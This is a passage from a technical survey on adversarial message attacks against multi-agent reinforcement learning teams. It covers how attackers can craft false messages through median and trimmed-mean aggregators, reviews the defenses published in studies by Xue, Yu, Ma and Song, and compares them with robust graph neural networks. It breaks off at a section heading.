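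A mixed-integer solver can handle the same problem. If the input $x$ of a ReLU can range from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the solver represents its output $y$ by

$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge x,\quad y \le u\,\delta,\quad y \le x - l(1-\delta),\quad \delta\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $\delta=1$ forces $y=x$, and $\delta=0$ forces $y=0$. The solver then maximizes $\ell_a-\ell_{a_0}$ once for each alternative action $a$. A ReLU whose input can't change sign within the box doesn't need a $\delta$. Fewer ReLUs need one when the box is narrow, so a robust aggregator that restricts the attacker also makes exact search easier.

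| Method | Cost | When to stop | What it means if there is no flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corners | $2^d$ evaluations | After the last corner | None exists if the logits are linear; otherwise one may |
| Random search | $N$ evaluations | At a flip, or after $N$ points | With 95% confidence, harmful aggregates fill less than about $3/N$ of the box |
| Evolutionary search | Population size × generations | At a flip, or when the best margin stops improving | One may still exist |
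| Branch and bound, mixed-integer | Can grow exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs | At a flip, or when every upper bound is negative | None exists, unless the solver ran out of time |

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, note that finding the smallest harmful change to an input is NP-hard and that exact mixed-integer methods don't scale to large networks. A ReLU network is linear within each region where no unit switches on or off, and their attack optimizes directly over those regions, without a guarantee of finding the smallest change. It beat a leading gradient attack in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%.

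Branch and bound is still the basis of advanced verifiers such as αβ-CROWN, according to *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026). Its running time depends heavily on which ReLU it splits next (*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, 2026). *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) allows 1,800 seconds per property, repeatedly runs a gradient attack to look for counterexamples, and stops early when a timeout seems likely. At that limit, checking ten cars at each step of a 40-step Traffic Junction episode could take 200 hours. Exact search is therefore more useful for analyzing recorded decisions than for attacking a team as it runs.

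### From a target aggregate to messages

Once the search has found a harmful aggregate, the attacker needs messages that produce it. For a median with odd $n$, every compromised sender can send the target itself, but identical messages may look suspicious, and only one sender has to send the exact value. The median is the $r$-th smallest value, where $r=(n+1)/2$. If $j$ honest values are below the target $t$ in some coordinate and none equals it, the median is still $t$ when one compromised sender sends $t$, $r-1-j$ others send anything below it, and the rest send anything above it.

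For the trimmed mean, let $g_k(t)$ be coordinate $k$ of the aggregate when all compromised senders send $t$ there. The attacker has to solve

$$g_k(t) = z_k$$

separately in each coordinate. The bisection described earlier gives an approximate answer. An exact one is also possible, because $g_k$ is a straight line between neighboring honest values, where the order of the received values doesn't change. The attacker can evaluate $g_k$ at the honest values, find the two results on either side of the target, and interpolate.

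Suppose five honest senders send 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6, two senders are compromised, and the receiver trims $b=2$ values from each end. If both compromised senders send the same value $t$ between 1 and 3, the aggregate is $(2t+3)/3$, which rises from 1.67 at $t=1$ to 3 at $t=3$. An aggregate of 2 requires $t=1.5$.

Bisection still works if each compromised sender can change each coordinate of its message by only a limited amount. Each sender sends the permitted value closest to $t$, so raising $t$ never lowers a message or the aggregate. If the true values in the example are 2 and 5 and each can change by at most 1, the attacker can produce any aggregate from 2.67 to 3.33. To produce 3.2, the senders send 2.6 and 4.

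### Fixed vocabularies and shared broadcasts

When agents choose messages from a fixed vocabulary, the attacker may be unable to reach most of the box, but exact search can become trivial. The aggregate doesn't depend on which agent sent which message, so four compromised senders with a vocabulary of four messages can produce at most 35 different aggregates, and the attacker can test them all.

Messages made of independent bits also keep the search small. The median of an odd number of bits is a majority vote, so one compromised sender controls only the bits on which the honest senders split evenly. If four honest senders set 16 bits at random, they split evenly on six bits on average, and six bits allow only 64 aggregates. Every reachable aggregate is a corner of the box, so enumerating corners is exact for any network. But if the vocabulary allows only one 1 per message, the attacker can't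 set the bits independently and has to search over messages instead of corners.

For longer messages, *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) makes the choice of which bits to flip differentiable. The attack computes a number $\delta$ for each bit $m$ and replaces the bit with $\delta(1-m)+(1-\delta)m$. A value of 1 flips the bit, 0 leaves it unchanged, and intermediate values provide a gradient during training. In a game where some robots must find a target for others, this attack flipped 7.5% of the bits, compared with 38.7% for a version that wrote new messages from scratch, and did more damage per flipped bit. The interceptor alters communication vectors after the system has combined them, so combining them with a median would offer no protection.

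A shared broadcast restricts the attacker in another way. Sun and colleagues' FoodCollector agents send each teammate a separate message, so an attacker can tailor its lies to one victim. If every agent receives the same broadcast, the false messages $M$ have to work against all the receivers the attacker cares about:

$$\max_M \sum_i w_i\, G_i\big(o_i, A(H_i,M)\big),$$

where $H_i$ is the set of honest messages that receiver $i$ gets, $G_i$ is its logit margin and $w_i$ is its importance to the attacker.

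Suppose two cars receive the same messages, with an honest median of 0.5 in the second coordinate. One car stops unless the median exceeds 0.55, and the other goes unless it falls below 0.45. The attacker can flip either decision but not both, because the median can't be both above 0.55 and below 0.45. When receivers hear from different honest senders, the same broadcast gives them different aggregates. The attacker then has to optimize the messages themselves, since it can't choose each receiver's aggregate independently.

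### Honest messages the attacker can't see

An attacker that can't see the honest messages can average over plausible ones, as mentioned earlier. It draws $K$ sets $H^{(1)},\dots,H^{(K)}$, along with the receiver's observation if that is hidden too, and solves

$$\max_M \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi\Big(G\big(o^{(k)},\,A(H^{(k)},M)\big)\Big).$$

The function $\phi$ converts a margin into a score. The attacker maximizes the average margin if $\phi(G)=G$, and the share of samples in which the action flips if $\phi(G)=1$ for positive margins and 0 otherwise.

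These objectives can conflict. Suppose the car that goes only when the first coordinate is between 1.4 and 1.6 uses a trimmed mean with $b=1$, and the attacker thinks the honest values are equally likely to be (0, 1, 3, 4) or (0, 0, 3, 4).

| False value | Aggregate in the first case | Aggregate in the second case | Average margin | Chance of a flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.17 | −0.67 | 50% |
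| 1.0 | 1.67 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.83 | 1.50 | −0.67 | 50% |

The average margin is the same for all three values, although 1.0 never works. An attacker would choose 1.0 if it averaged the two sets of honest values and attacked the result. Since the flip rate has no useful gradient, the attacker can maximize it with a gradient-free search or use a smooth $\phi$ that rises steeply from 0 to 1 around a margin of zero.

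Hiding the honest messages doesn't protect this car if it uses a median, because sending 1.5 makes the median 1.5 in both cases.

The samples should be whole sets of messages from simulated episodes that match what the compromised senders have observed. Drawing each sender's message separately would miss correlations, such as two cars reporting the same hazard. The attacker should test its final messages on fresh samples, since it chose those messages for their success on the original samples. With 100 fresh samples, the standard error of the measured flip rate is at most five percentage points.

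### The attacker's decision process

Over a whole episode, the attacker faces a sequence of choices in which each attack changes the situations that follow. Because the team's weights are fixed, everything outside the attacker behaves like an ordinary environment. If the attacker sees everything relevant, its problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice:

- The state $x$ contains the environment's state, the honest messages and anything the agents remember.
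- The attacker's action is the set of false messages $M$.
- Its reward is $-r$, the negative of the team's reward.

Its best achievable value from each state satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V(x)=\max_{M}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-r+\gamma V(x')\,\big|\,x,M\big],$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that weights future rewards.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls the attacker's problem a "meta-MDP" and shows that the attacker can find optimal attacks by planning in polynomial time, or learn them with standard reinforcement learning. This is most useful when states and actions are few enough to list. When each message contains many real numbers, the attacker has to approximate. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), which trains a neural network to attack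 an agent's observations, puts "optimal" in quotation marks for this reason. An attacker that sees only part of the state also needs to remember past observations, because the current ones may not show what is happening elsewhere.

In the corridor example from earlier, greedy flipping sent the robot left, where it still earned 5 points. Solving the Bellman equation backward avoids this mistake. If the robot goes right, the attacker can reduce its earnings to zero at the second choice, so going right is worth 0 to the attacker and going left is worth −5. The attacker therefore does not flip the first choice.

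For a single receiver, the problem is often much smaller than it looks. If the receiver picks actions deterministically and doesn't carry the aggregate forward in its memory, the aggregate matters only through the action it causes. Let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be the set of actions that some aggregate in the box can cause. The attacker can then solve

$$V(x)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-r+\gamma V(x')\,\big|\,x,a\big].$$

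In Traffic Junction, this leaves at most two choices per step, however long the messages are. The simplification fails if the receiver has memory, because two aggregates that cause the same action now may lead to different actions later.

### Learning the messages directly

The most general approach is to train a network that outputs false messages. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) does this with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using the negative of the team's reward as the attacker's reward. Each malicious agent bases its false message on its own history, the combined message it received and the message it would honestly have sent. It doesn't need to see the other agents' messages separately, because training averages over whatever they send. A penalty keeps false messages close to honest ones.

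This attack doesn't need the receiver's weights, but a median could make the attacker hard to train for much the same reason that it blocks gradients. PPO varies the attacker's messages slightly and compares the resulting rewards. If a false value is far outside the median's interval, small variations don't change the aggregate, so any differences in reward are noise. An attacker that sees the honest messages can avoid this by having its network choose a position within each reachable interval instead of a raw message.

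Xue and colleagues also assume that malicious agents don't communicate with one another, to stay covert. This makes a median harder to attack, because compromised senders can hit a target in the interior of the box only if their values are suitably placed around it.

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use more knowledge of the team. They train a cooperative team, freeze it, and replace one member with an agent that maximizes only its own reward. The new agent's training gradient passes through the communication channel and the other agents' policies, so it learns how its messages affect their actions. The team combines messages by operations such as sums or averages, whereas a median would block much of the training gradient. Unlike a saboteur, the agent harms its teammates only when doing so increases its own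 reward.

In Wu and colleagues' predator-prey game, learned flips of message bits lowered reward, while random flips had almost no effect, regardless of how many bits were flipped. They suggest that random flips had little effect because predators also use their own observations, which random flips don't override.

### Choosing an action before choosing a message

PA-AD, an observation attack that Sun and colleagues introduced in 2021, works in two stages. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning which action the victim should take, and an "actor" then uses the victim's weights to find an input that produces that action. If the victim samples its actions from a distribution, the director instead picks a direction in which to shift the probabilities. Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director yields an optimal attack, provided the actor solves its problem exactly.

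The table compares PA-AD with a direct attack that learned to output the altered observations. It shows the victim's average reward, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Task | Victim's input | No attack | Direct attack | Two-stage attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | Image | 21 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | Image | 96 | 94 | 19 |
| Ant | 111 numbers | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 numbers | 7,117 | −660 | −356 |

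The direct attack had as many training steps as PA-AD in the two Atari games but barely affected the victim. It did better on HalfCheetah, where it had only 17 numbers to choose, but results varied so much between episodes that the difference may not be meaningful. An attacker controlling three senders with 50-coordinate messages would have to choose 150 numbers per step, which favors the two-stage approach if the comparison carries over from observations to messages. The Pong result also shows that a learned attacker can fail completely even when highly damaging inputs exist, so a defense that withstands one may still be vulnerable.

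With a median or trimmed mean, one step of a two-stage attack would look like this:

1. Compute the reachable box from the honest messages.
2. For each action, search the box for an aggregate that makes the receiver take it.
3. Let the director choose among the actions for which the search succeeded.
4. Convert the chosen aggregate into messages and send them.
5. Train the director on the reward that actually follows.

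The third step matters because the attacker may be unable to make the agent take the most harmful action. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, when they attacked one unit's observations in a five-unit StarCraft team. They first trained an adversarial policy that controlled the unit directly, then tried to cause the same actions by changing what the unit observed.

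Under direct control, the learned policy lowered the team's average reward from 20 to 9.39. A greedy rule that always took the action with the lowest Q-value lowered it to 10.52, and random actions lowered it to 11.10. Planning therefore helped the attack, but most of the damage came from losing a useful teammate. The greedy unit walked away and hid until the battle was over. The learned one hid until its team was nearly defeated, then usually moved into the enemy's view and died too.

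The ranking reversed when the attacker could only make small changes to observations. With the smallest step size tested, the greedy targets reduced the team's win rate to 2%, but the learned targets left it at 83%. Lin and colleagues found that the search often failed when the target action's Q-value was far below the preferred action's. They penalized this gap when training the adversarial policy, but the win rate fell only to 81% at the same step size. With larger changes, both versions reduced it to zero.

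This mismatch affects PA-AD less because its director trains on what the victim does after the actor's attempt. The mismatch matters more with a robust aggregator, since the attacker can't make the target action possible just by enlarging its changes.

Attacking several receivers at once makes the search large again. Nine cars with two actions each have 512 joint actions, and a shared broadcast may be able to cause only a few of them. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AdapAM, a two-stage attack that picks one victim at each step and then an action for that victim, which leaves 18 choices for nine cars. AdapAM doesn't need the team's weights, because it trains imitation agents and computes its perturbations on them. Chen and colleagues report that it was almost always the strongest of five attacks across eight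 environments. However, it alters observations, so adapting it to messages would mean replacing its perturbation step with a search over each victim's reachable aggregates.

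## What has been tested in communicating reinforcement learning teams

A literature search found no direct test of the attacks described so far. In such a test, an attacker would optimize messages through the median or trimmed mean that a team uses to combine them, and the experimenters would count action flips and measure the lost return. A study like this may still exist, but every experiment the search found lacks at least one of these parts.

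Some tests do not use median or trimmed-mean aggregation. Standen and colleagues use white-box gradients, but their receivers take each message as a separate input. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's work, a self-interested agent lies to a team that combines messages by summing or averaging them. When the cooperative agents kept training alongside the self-interested agent, the team recovered fully and that agent did much worse than before.

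Other studies apply robust aggregators to model parameters or actions rather than messages. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Resilient Multi agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft medoid Based Aggregation* apply them to the model parameters that agents exchange while they learn. In the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), a defense by Sun and colleagues, the policy computes an action for each of several random subsets of the messages. If actions are continuous, AME takes the median of the computed actions, as *Certifiably Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains.

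### A median in a flocking controller

In Bhowmick and colleagues' flocking system, each agent computes coordinate-wise medians of the states it receives from other agents and feeds them into a small neural network that outputs an acceleration. The network learned by imitating a central controller that sees every agent, so the system is closely related to the reinforcement learning benchmarks but is not one of them. The agents have no discrete actions that an attack could flip. Bhowmick and colleagues measure how much the agents' velocities differ and the distances between neighbors.

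One simulation had 100 agents that could communicate within 2 meters of one another, and an attacker that replaced the states sent by five of them. The attacker needs to know only how many numbers a state contains. Under the threat model it can send anything, but in the simulation it drew each false number at random from between −0.3 and 0.3. After 300 time steps, the agents that used a median were moving in formation, while those that used an average had scattered. Without an attack, the two controllers performed about equally well.

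Testing with this fixed perturbation shows that a median can protect this controller from small random errors in 5% of the team, with little loss of performance when nobody attacks. It doesn't show what happens when the attacker sends huge values or chooses values to do harm.

The false values were tiny at first compared with the honest ones. Part of each state is the sum of the velocity differences between an agent and its neighbors, and each velocity component starts as a random number between −3 and 3 meters per second. If the agents are spread evenly over a disc with the stated radius of 10 meters, an agent near the middle has about four neighbors, and its sum has a standard deviation of almost 8. A false value below 0.3 is practically zero on that scale. Once the flock has aligned, the honest sums are close to zero, so an error of 0.3 is relatively large. Averaging passes on part of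 that error at every step, which may be why it failed against such small values.

An adaptive attacker would probably concentrate on the early steps, because the range over which it can move the median is wide while neighbors disagree and shrinks as they align. Two agents that start side by side and move apart at 3 meters per second lose direct contact after about 67 steps. Wrong accelerations in those first steps might split the flock permanently, even without extreme values. Bhowmick and colleagues leave attacks designed for flocking to future work.

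Testing with small values also can't show whether every agent had the honest majority of neighbors that a median needs. If the five compromised agents are placed at random, an agent with four neighbors has about a 1% chance that at least two of them are compromised, so roughly one agent in the group would lack an honest majority at the start. Huge values would dominate that agent's aggregate, but values below 0.3 would change it little.

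Bhowmick and colleagues argue that a robust aggregation layer makes the whole controller robust, but their proof shows only that the aggregate stays bounded. That bound adds little, because the controller's hidden units use tanh, which always outputs a number between −1 and 1. If the output layer is linear, even an enormous aggregate would produce a bounded acceleration, though that acceleration could still be wrong.

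### Retraining the attacker against a message filter

Xue and colleagues tested a defensive message filter before and after the attacker adapted to it. Before the team combines its messages, one network estimates how likely each message is to be false, and another replaces the suspicious ones with a reconstruction of what an honest agent would have sent. The filter learns from the team's reward and from labels that identify the false messages. The attacker doesn't know the receiver's weights and learns what to send by reinforcement learning.

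The main experiment used CommNet, which averages messages, in a Predator-Prey game with three predators, one of them malicious. One version of the game had no penalty for failed catches, and the other deducted 0.5 points for each.

| Stage | Failed catches free | Failed catches cost 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker untrained, messages close to random noise | No obvious drop in return | No obvious drop in return |
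| Attacker trained | Return falls 40% | Return falls 33% |
| Filter trained against that attacker | Return approaches its level without an attack | Return approaches its level without an attack |
| Attacker retrained against the frozen filter | Return falls about 30% | Return falls about 20% |

The first row is effectively a fixed-perturbation test, and an ordinary average passes it. Random noise did no visible harm to the team, but an attacker that had learned what to send cut its return by 40%. Showing that a median withstands random noise in such a task therefore does not show that it is better than a mean.

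If the experiment had stopped at the third row, the filter would have looked successful. But it had learned to recognize one attacker's messages, and a new attacker learned to send different ones. A median isn't trained on past attacks, so it doesn't have this weakness, but an attacker can still learn which values inside the reachable interval are harmful.

Xue and colleagues also tested the filter in Traffic Junction on TarMAC teams, which use attention to weight messages. On the easy version, the attack lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, not far above the 84.9% that *TarMAC* reports for a team without messages. The filter raised it to 96.4%. On the hard version, the attack lowered the rate from 94.9% to 88.8% and the filter raised it to 93.2%, but the last two figures have margins of 7 to 8 points, so the recovery could be due to chance.

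In two further StarCraft tasks, two of the four agents were malicious. Each honest agent received messages from two malicious teammates and one honest one, so a median would have offered no protection. The filter still restored cooperation because it learns what false messages look like, though it needed more training. The three-predator game, like any three-agent task, couldn't have tested a median.

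To make the filter harder to exploit, Xue and colleagues developed ℜ-MACRL, which trains a population of attackers and filters. In each round, a new attacker learns to beat the current mixture of filters, and a new filter learns to withstand the current mixture of attackers. In all six main scenarios, the defender's expected return was 2% to 11% higher than with a single filter. These gains are much smaller than the 20% to 30% losses that retraining the attacker had caused. A stricter test would freeze the final mixture of filters and train a new attacker against it.

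Later work extended the idea from the filter to the team. *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* alternates between training the team and evolving a population of message attackers.

### Weighting messages by their reliability

A receiver can also give each message a weight according to how believable it looks. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, call their version ADMAC. The receiver computes a preference for each action from its own observations and adds a weighted preference from each message:

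$$v_a = q_a(o) + \sum_j w(o,m_j)\,q_a(o,m_j).$$

A softmax then turns the totals $v_a$ into action probabilities. The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, comes from a reliability estimator. This is a separate network that compares the message with what the receiver has seen. For example, the weight should be low if a message gives the target's location as a place the receiver has already searched.

The estimator learned from about 300,000 labeled messages, including random ones and some produced by a gradient attack. A message counts as reliable if it favors the action the receiver would have taken without interference. This rule can therefore label an honest message unreliable or a false one reliable.

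Yu and colleagues tested teams of five agents in FoodCollector, Predator-Prey and Treasure Hunt, a game in which agents collect one another's treasures. The attacker altered each message with a given probability, in one of four ways:

- It added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to messages whose coordinates range from −1 to 1.
- It drew ten random messages and sent the most harmful one.
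- It took a single gradient step of size 1 in every coordinate.
- It took five gradient steps of size 0.3.

Overall, ADMAC teams finished their tasks faster than undefended TarMAC teams, teams trained on attacked messages, and teams using AME. Yu and colleagues plot the completion times but do not tabulate them. They found Gaussian noise to be the weakest attack and used it mainly to gauge how much an undefended team depends on its messages. Results under Gaussian noise give little evidence about whether ADMAC can resist deliberately false messages.

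The gradient attacks were adaptive if their gradients passed through the reliability estimator. According to the formulas, they did, because the attack minimizes the final probability of the best action, which depends on the reliability weights, and the estimator is differentiable. But Yu and colleagues don't state whether their code computed the full gradient or treated the weights as constants.

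Even the full gradient might have taken little account of the estimator. The estimator's two-way softmax makes $w$ a sigmoid of a single score $s$, so the gradient of one message's contribution is

$$\nabla(w\,q_a) = w\,\nabla q_a + w(1-w)\,q_a\nabla s.$$

The search starts from the honest message, where the weight may well be close to 1. If $w=0.99$, the first term has a coefficient of 0.99 and the second a coefficient of 0.0099. The attack then mostly follows the policy's gradient and barely accounts for how changing the message could reduce the weight the receiver gives it. This is a form of gradient masking. An attacker could avoid it by using $s$ directly, for example by searching for the most harmful message that keeps $s$ above a chosen level. Yu and colleagues didn't report such an attack.

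The other searches were also limited. If harmful messages make up 1% of the message space, ten random draws miss them all about 90% of the time. In additional experiments, the attacker tried to maximize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities with and without the attack. Like the squared distance between actions, this divergence has zero gradient at the starting point, so a single gradient step would either do nothing or follow rounding errors.

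The comparison with AME also tested it beyond its guarantee, which covers only one false message for a receiver with four teammates. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker altered each message with a probability of 30%, so at least two of the four would be false about 35% of the time. A median would also have lost its protection in those cases.

Unlike a median, ADMAC adds the whole preference of a highly weighted message to the total, whatever the other messages recommend. A single convincing false message can therefore mislead the receiving agent even when most senders are honest. Both methods have trouble with a true message that only one agent can send, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC's estimator has difficulty judging such a message.

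### Making teams less dependent on a few channels

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, changed how the team communicates instead of how it processes messages. They had noticed that learned communication tends to concentrate on a few channels. In T2MAC, a method in which agents learn whom to talk to, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication. Their method, DMAC, trains an adversary to find and block the most important channels, then retrains the team under this interference so that it learns to use others.

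Ma and colleagues tested DMAC with two attacks. The heuristic attack sends random messages within the valid range. The learned attack uses reinforcement learning to minimize the victim's reward, and they call it white-box because it has access to that reward. The table gives task completion rates for T2MAC with and without DMAC.

| Task | Agents | No attack, without / with DMAC | Random messages, without / with DMAC | Learned attack, without / with DMAC |
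| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCraft | 9 | 81.2% / 83.7% | 32.1% / 69.9% | 27.8% / 60.4% |
| Cooperative Navigation | 7 | 87.4% / 89.5% | 37.7% / 70.1% | 30.1% / 62.7% |
| Traffic Junction | 10 | 91.7% / 93.8% | 43.6% / 73.8% | 45.8% / 70.4% |
| Predator-Prey | 8 | 88.6% / 90.7% | 39.1% / 74.4% | 37.9% / 66.3% |

DMAC roughly doubled StarCraft wins under attack and didn't lower performance when there was no attack. AME and the method from Xue and colleagues helped much less. Under the learned attack in StarCraft, AME raised T2MAC's win rate from 27.8% to 37.6%, and Xue and colleagues' method raised it to 33.2%.

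The random messages did surprising damage here, whereas untrained attackers had barely affected CommNet. The two experiments differ in the communication method, the tasks and probably the extent of the attack, so the results don't conflict. For DMAC, the random-message results show that the retrained teams depend less on any one message being right, but not how they would cope with false messages designed to mislead them.

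The learned attack should settle that, but there are two reasons for caution. First, in Traffic Junction it did slightly less damage to undefended T2MAC than random messages did. The gap is only two points, and Ma and colleagues give no margins of error, but an attacker that does no better than random messages has probably not found the most harmful ones. Second, they describe the DMAC team as facing "the same attack" as the original team, which could mean that they reused an attacker trained against the original team or that they trained a new one against DMAC. The attack would have adapted to DMAC only in the second case.

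Spreading communication out might also help median aggregation, because an agent that receives messages from more teammates can tolerate more compromised ones, but Ma and colleagues didn't test a median.

### Messages built to survive noise

In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) changed how agents encode messages. Their system, Herm, represents each fact an agent shares as a combination of long random vectors. Such vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a moderately distorted message still resembles the original more than any other message. The receiver sums the messages, weighting each by how similar the sender's observations are to its own.

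Song and colleagues attacked Herm with gradients of the receiver's policy. They note that Herm's simple structure lets these gradients flow back to the messages unobstructed, so the attack was computed through the defense. They compared Herm with CroMAC and with a combination of AME and MAIC, an existing communication method. Yuan, Jiang and colleagues designed CroMAC in *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) to give agents guaranteed lower bounds on the values of their actions. The table shows success rates in percent for a StarCraft task and for Hallway, a simple coordination task. The step size is given as a fraction of the messages' typical maximum value.

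| Task and method | No attack | One step, 0.1 | One step, 0.3 | One step, 0.5 | Five steps, 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCraft (5m_large), Herm | 67.2 | 58.3 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 33.9 |
| StarCraft (5m_large), MAIC with AME | 48.9 | 44.1 | 26.5 | 15.1 | 36 |
| Hallway 4, Herm | 100 | 99.0 | 95.5 | 92.7 | 97.5 |
| Hallway 4, CroMAC | 99.3 | 16.2 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 17.3 |

Herm was very robust in Hallway but not in StarCraft, where the strongest one-step attack left it with 28% of its original success rate, compared with 31% for MAIC with AME. Herm still won more often than MAIC with AME, but only because it started from a higher rate.

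The five-step attack unexpectedly did less damage than the one-step attack. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign of masked gradients, but the cause here may simply be a tighter limit on the five-step attack. The one-step attack moves every coordinate by the full step size. With 256 coordinates and a step of 0.5, the message moves a straight-line distance of eight times the typical maximum value. The formula for the five-step attack appears to limit this distance to the typical maximum value itself. The two attacks can't be compared fairly until they have the same limit.

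Song and colleagues add random noise to every channel, and their formulas for the gradient attacks don't limit the number of messages either. Medians and other robust aggregators are meant to counter a different threat, in which a few messages can change a lot. If every message can shift by up to $\delta$ in a coordinate, the median, the trimmed mean and the ordinary mean can all shift by $\delta$. Herm's message format is meant for smaller changes in many messages.

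Without any attack, MAIC with AME succeeded only 5.3% of the time in Hallway 4. Song and colleagues explain that every message is essential in such a small task, so a method that leaves some out loses information the team needs. A median could also lose needed information, so any test of it should include a team that nobody attacks.

### How the attacks compare

*BARD-MARL* (2026), which tries to detect compromised agents among traffic signals, still uses four fixed attacks. Compromised signals always choose the same phase, invert their queue reports, add random noise to their observations, or all switch to the same phase. They make up 10% to 30% of the team, and the detector is given that share in advance. Good results on these four behaviors would not show that the detector could also spot an agent trying to look normal.

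The table compares the main tests by whether the attack took the defense into account.

| Study | Aggregator | Task | Attack | Did the attack use the defense? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bhowmick and colleagues | Coordinate-wise median | Flocking, 100 agents, 5 compromised | Random values from −0.3 to 0.3 | No | Flock holds; it scatters with an average |
| Xue and colleagues | Average after a message filter | Predator-Prey, 3 agents, 1 compromised | Learned before the filter existed | No | Return almost fully restored |
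| Xue and colleagues | Same | Same | Retrained against the filter | Yes | Return falls about 20% to 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | Sum weighted by reliability | Three tasks, 5 agents | Gaussian noise | No | Fastest overall of four methods |
| Yu and colleagues | Same | Same | Ten random draws; one or five gradient steps | Yes by the formulas, perhaps only weakly | Fastest overall of four methods |
| Ma and colleagues | T2MAC's learned combination, retrained with DMAC | StarCraft, 9 agents | Random messages | No | 69.9% wins, 83.7% without an attack |
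| Ma and colleagues | Same | Same | Learned by reinforcement learning | Unclear | 60.4% wins |
| Song and colleagues | Sum weighted by similarity | StarCraft, 5m_large | One gradient step of 0.5 | Yes | 18.6% wins, 67.2% without an attack |

The only median in the table was tested against an attack that didn't take the aggregator or the controller into account. Only Xue and colleagues' experiment tests the same filter against both attacks that adapt to the defense and attacks that don't, and adapting undid much of the recovery. That filter was a trained network, so we can't assume a median would lose the same amount.

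Ma and colleagues' environments would suit a direct test better than most. If every car in their ten-car Traffic Junction heard from all the others, experimenters could test the median with one to four compromised senders while most of the messages each car received were still honest.

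## Adaptive attacks on the same aggregators in graph and federated learning

Graph neural networks are the closest substitute for the missing test. Each node of a graph, such as a paper in a citation network, receives vectors from its neighbors, combines them with a fixed rule and passes the result through trained weights. After the last layer, the network assigns the node a class. Chen and colleagues write one layer as

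$$a_v = A\big(\{h_u : u\in\mathcal{N}_v\}\big), \qquad h_v = \sigma(a_v W),$$

where $h_u$ is the vector of neighbor $u$, $A$ is the aggregator, $W$ contains the trained weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. This is nearly the decision step of a communicating agent, with neighbors as senders and the predicted class as the action. A two-layer network corresponds to two rounds of messages, and a changed prediction corresponds to an action flip. One difference is that $\mathcal{N}_v$ includes the node itself, so every aggregate contains at least one vector of the receiver's own.

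### Median and trimmed-mean graph networks

Chen and colleagues replaced the usual weighted mean with a coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean and left the rest of the network unchanged. They then attacked 1,000 test nodes with Nettack, an algorithm that adds or removes edges one at a time to change a chosen node's classification. The attacker could change one to five edges, either the target's own (direct attacks) or edges elsewhere (indirect attacks).

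They score each network's robustness by multiplying its accuracy at each budget by the number of changed edges and adding the results. The maximum score is 15, so dividing by 15 gives an average accuracy weighted toward larger budgets, which the table shows in percent.

| Dataset | No attack, mean / median | Direct attack, mean / median | Indirect attack, mean / median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
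| Cora | 86.6 / 87.0 | 13.7 / 30.6 | 63.3 / 76.8 |
| Cora-ML | 86.0 / 86.1 | 19.7 / 37.9 | 67.2 / 77.5 |
| Citeseer | 71.2 / 72.4 | 13.2 / 24.5 | 52.1 / 62.9 |
| Pubmed | 85.7 / 86.0 | 7.6 / 24.7 | 60.8 / 79.3 |

The median did not reduce accuracy on clean data and roughly doubled or tripled it under direct attack, but most attacked nodes were still misclassified. This is partly because a node in Cora has about four neighbors on average, so five false neighbors contribute as many vectors as the node and its honest neighbors combined.

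The trimmed mean scored within three percentage points of the median everywhere, but it is hardly a separate test because Chen and colleagues trimmed 45% of the values from each end. For any node that aggregates ten or fewer vectors, this leaves only the one or two middle values, so the trimmed mean equals the median.

Nettack chooses edges by their effect on a simplified, linear graph network that averages each node's neighbors, regardless of the target's aggregator, so these results measure how robust a median is to an attack designed for a mean. To show how fragile the mean is, Chen and colleagues had already used a stronger test, which tries every possible change of a single edge. This search needs no gradients and would work just as well on a median, but they report it only for the mean.

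The stated reason a median should survive one false edge is that every node aggregates at least two honest vectors, its own and a neighbor's, so a single false vector is always in the minority. That keeps the aggregate bounded. But with two honest values and one false one, an attacker can move the median in each coordinate anywhere between the two honest values, which may be enough to change the predicted class.

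### Seven defenses and an attacker who knows them

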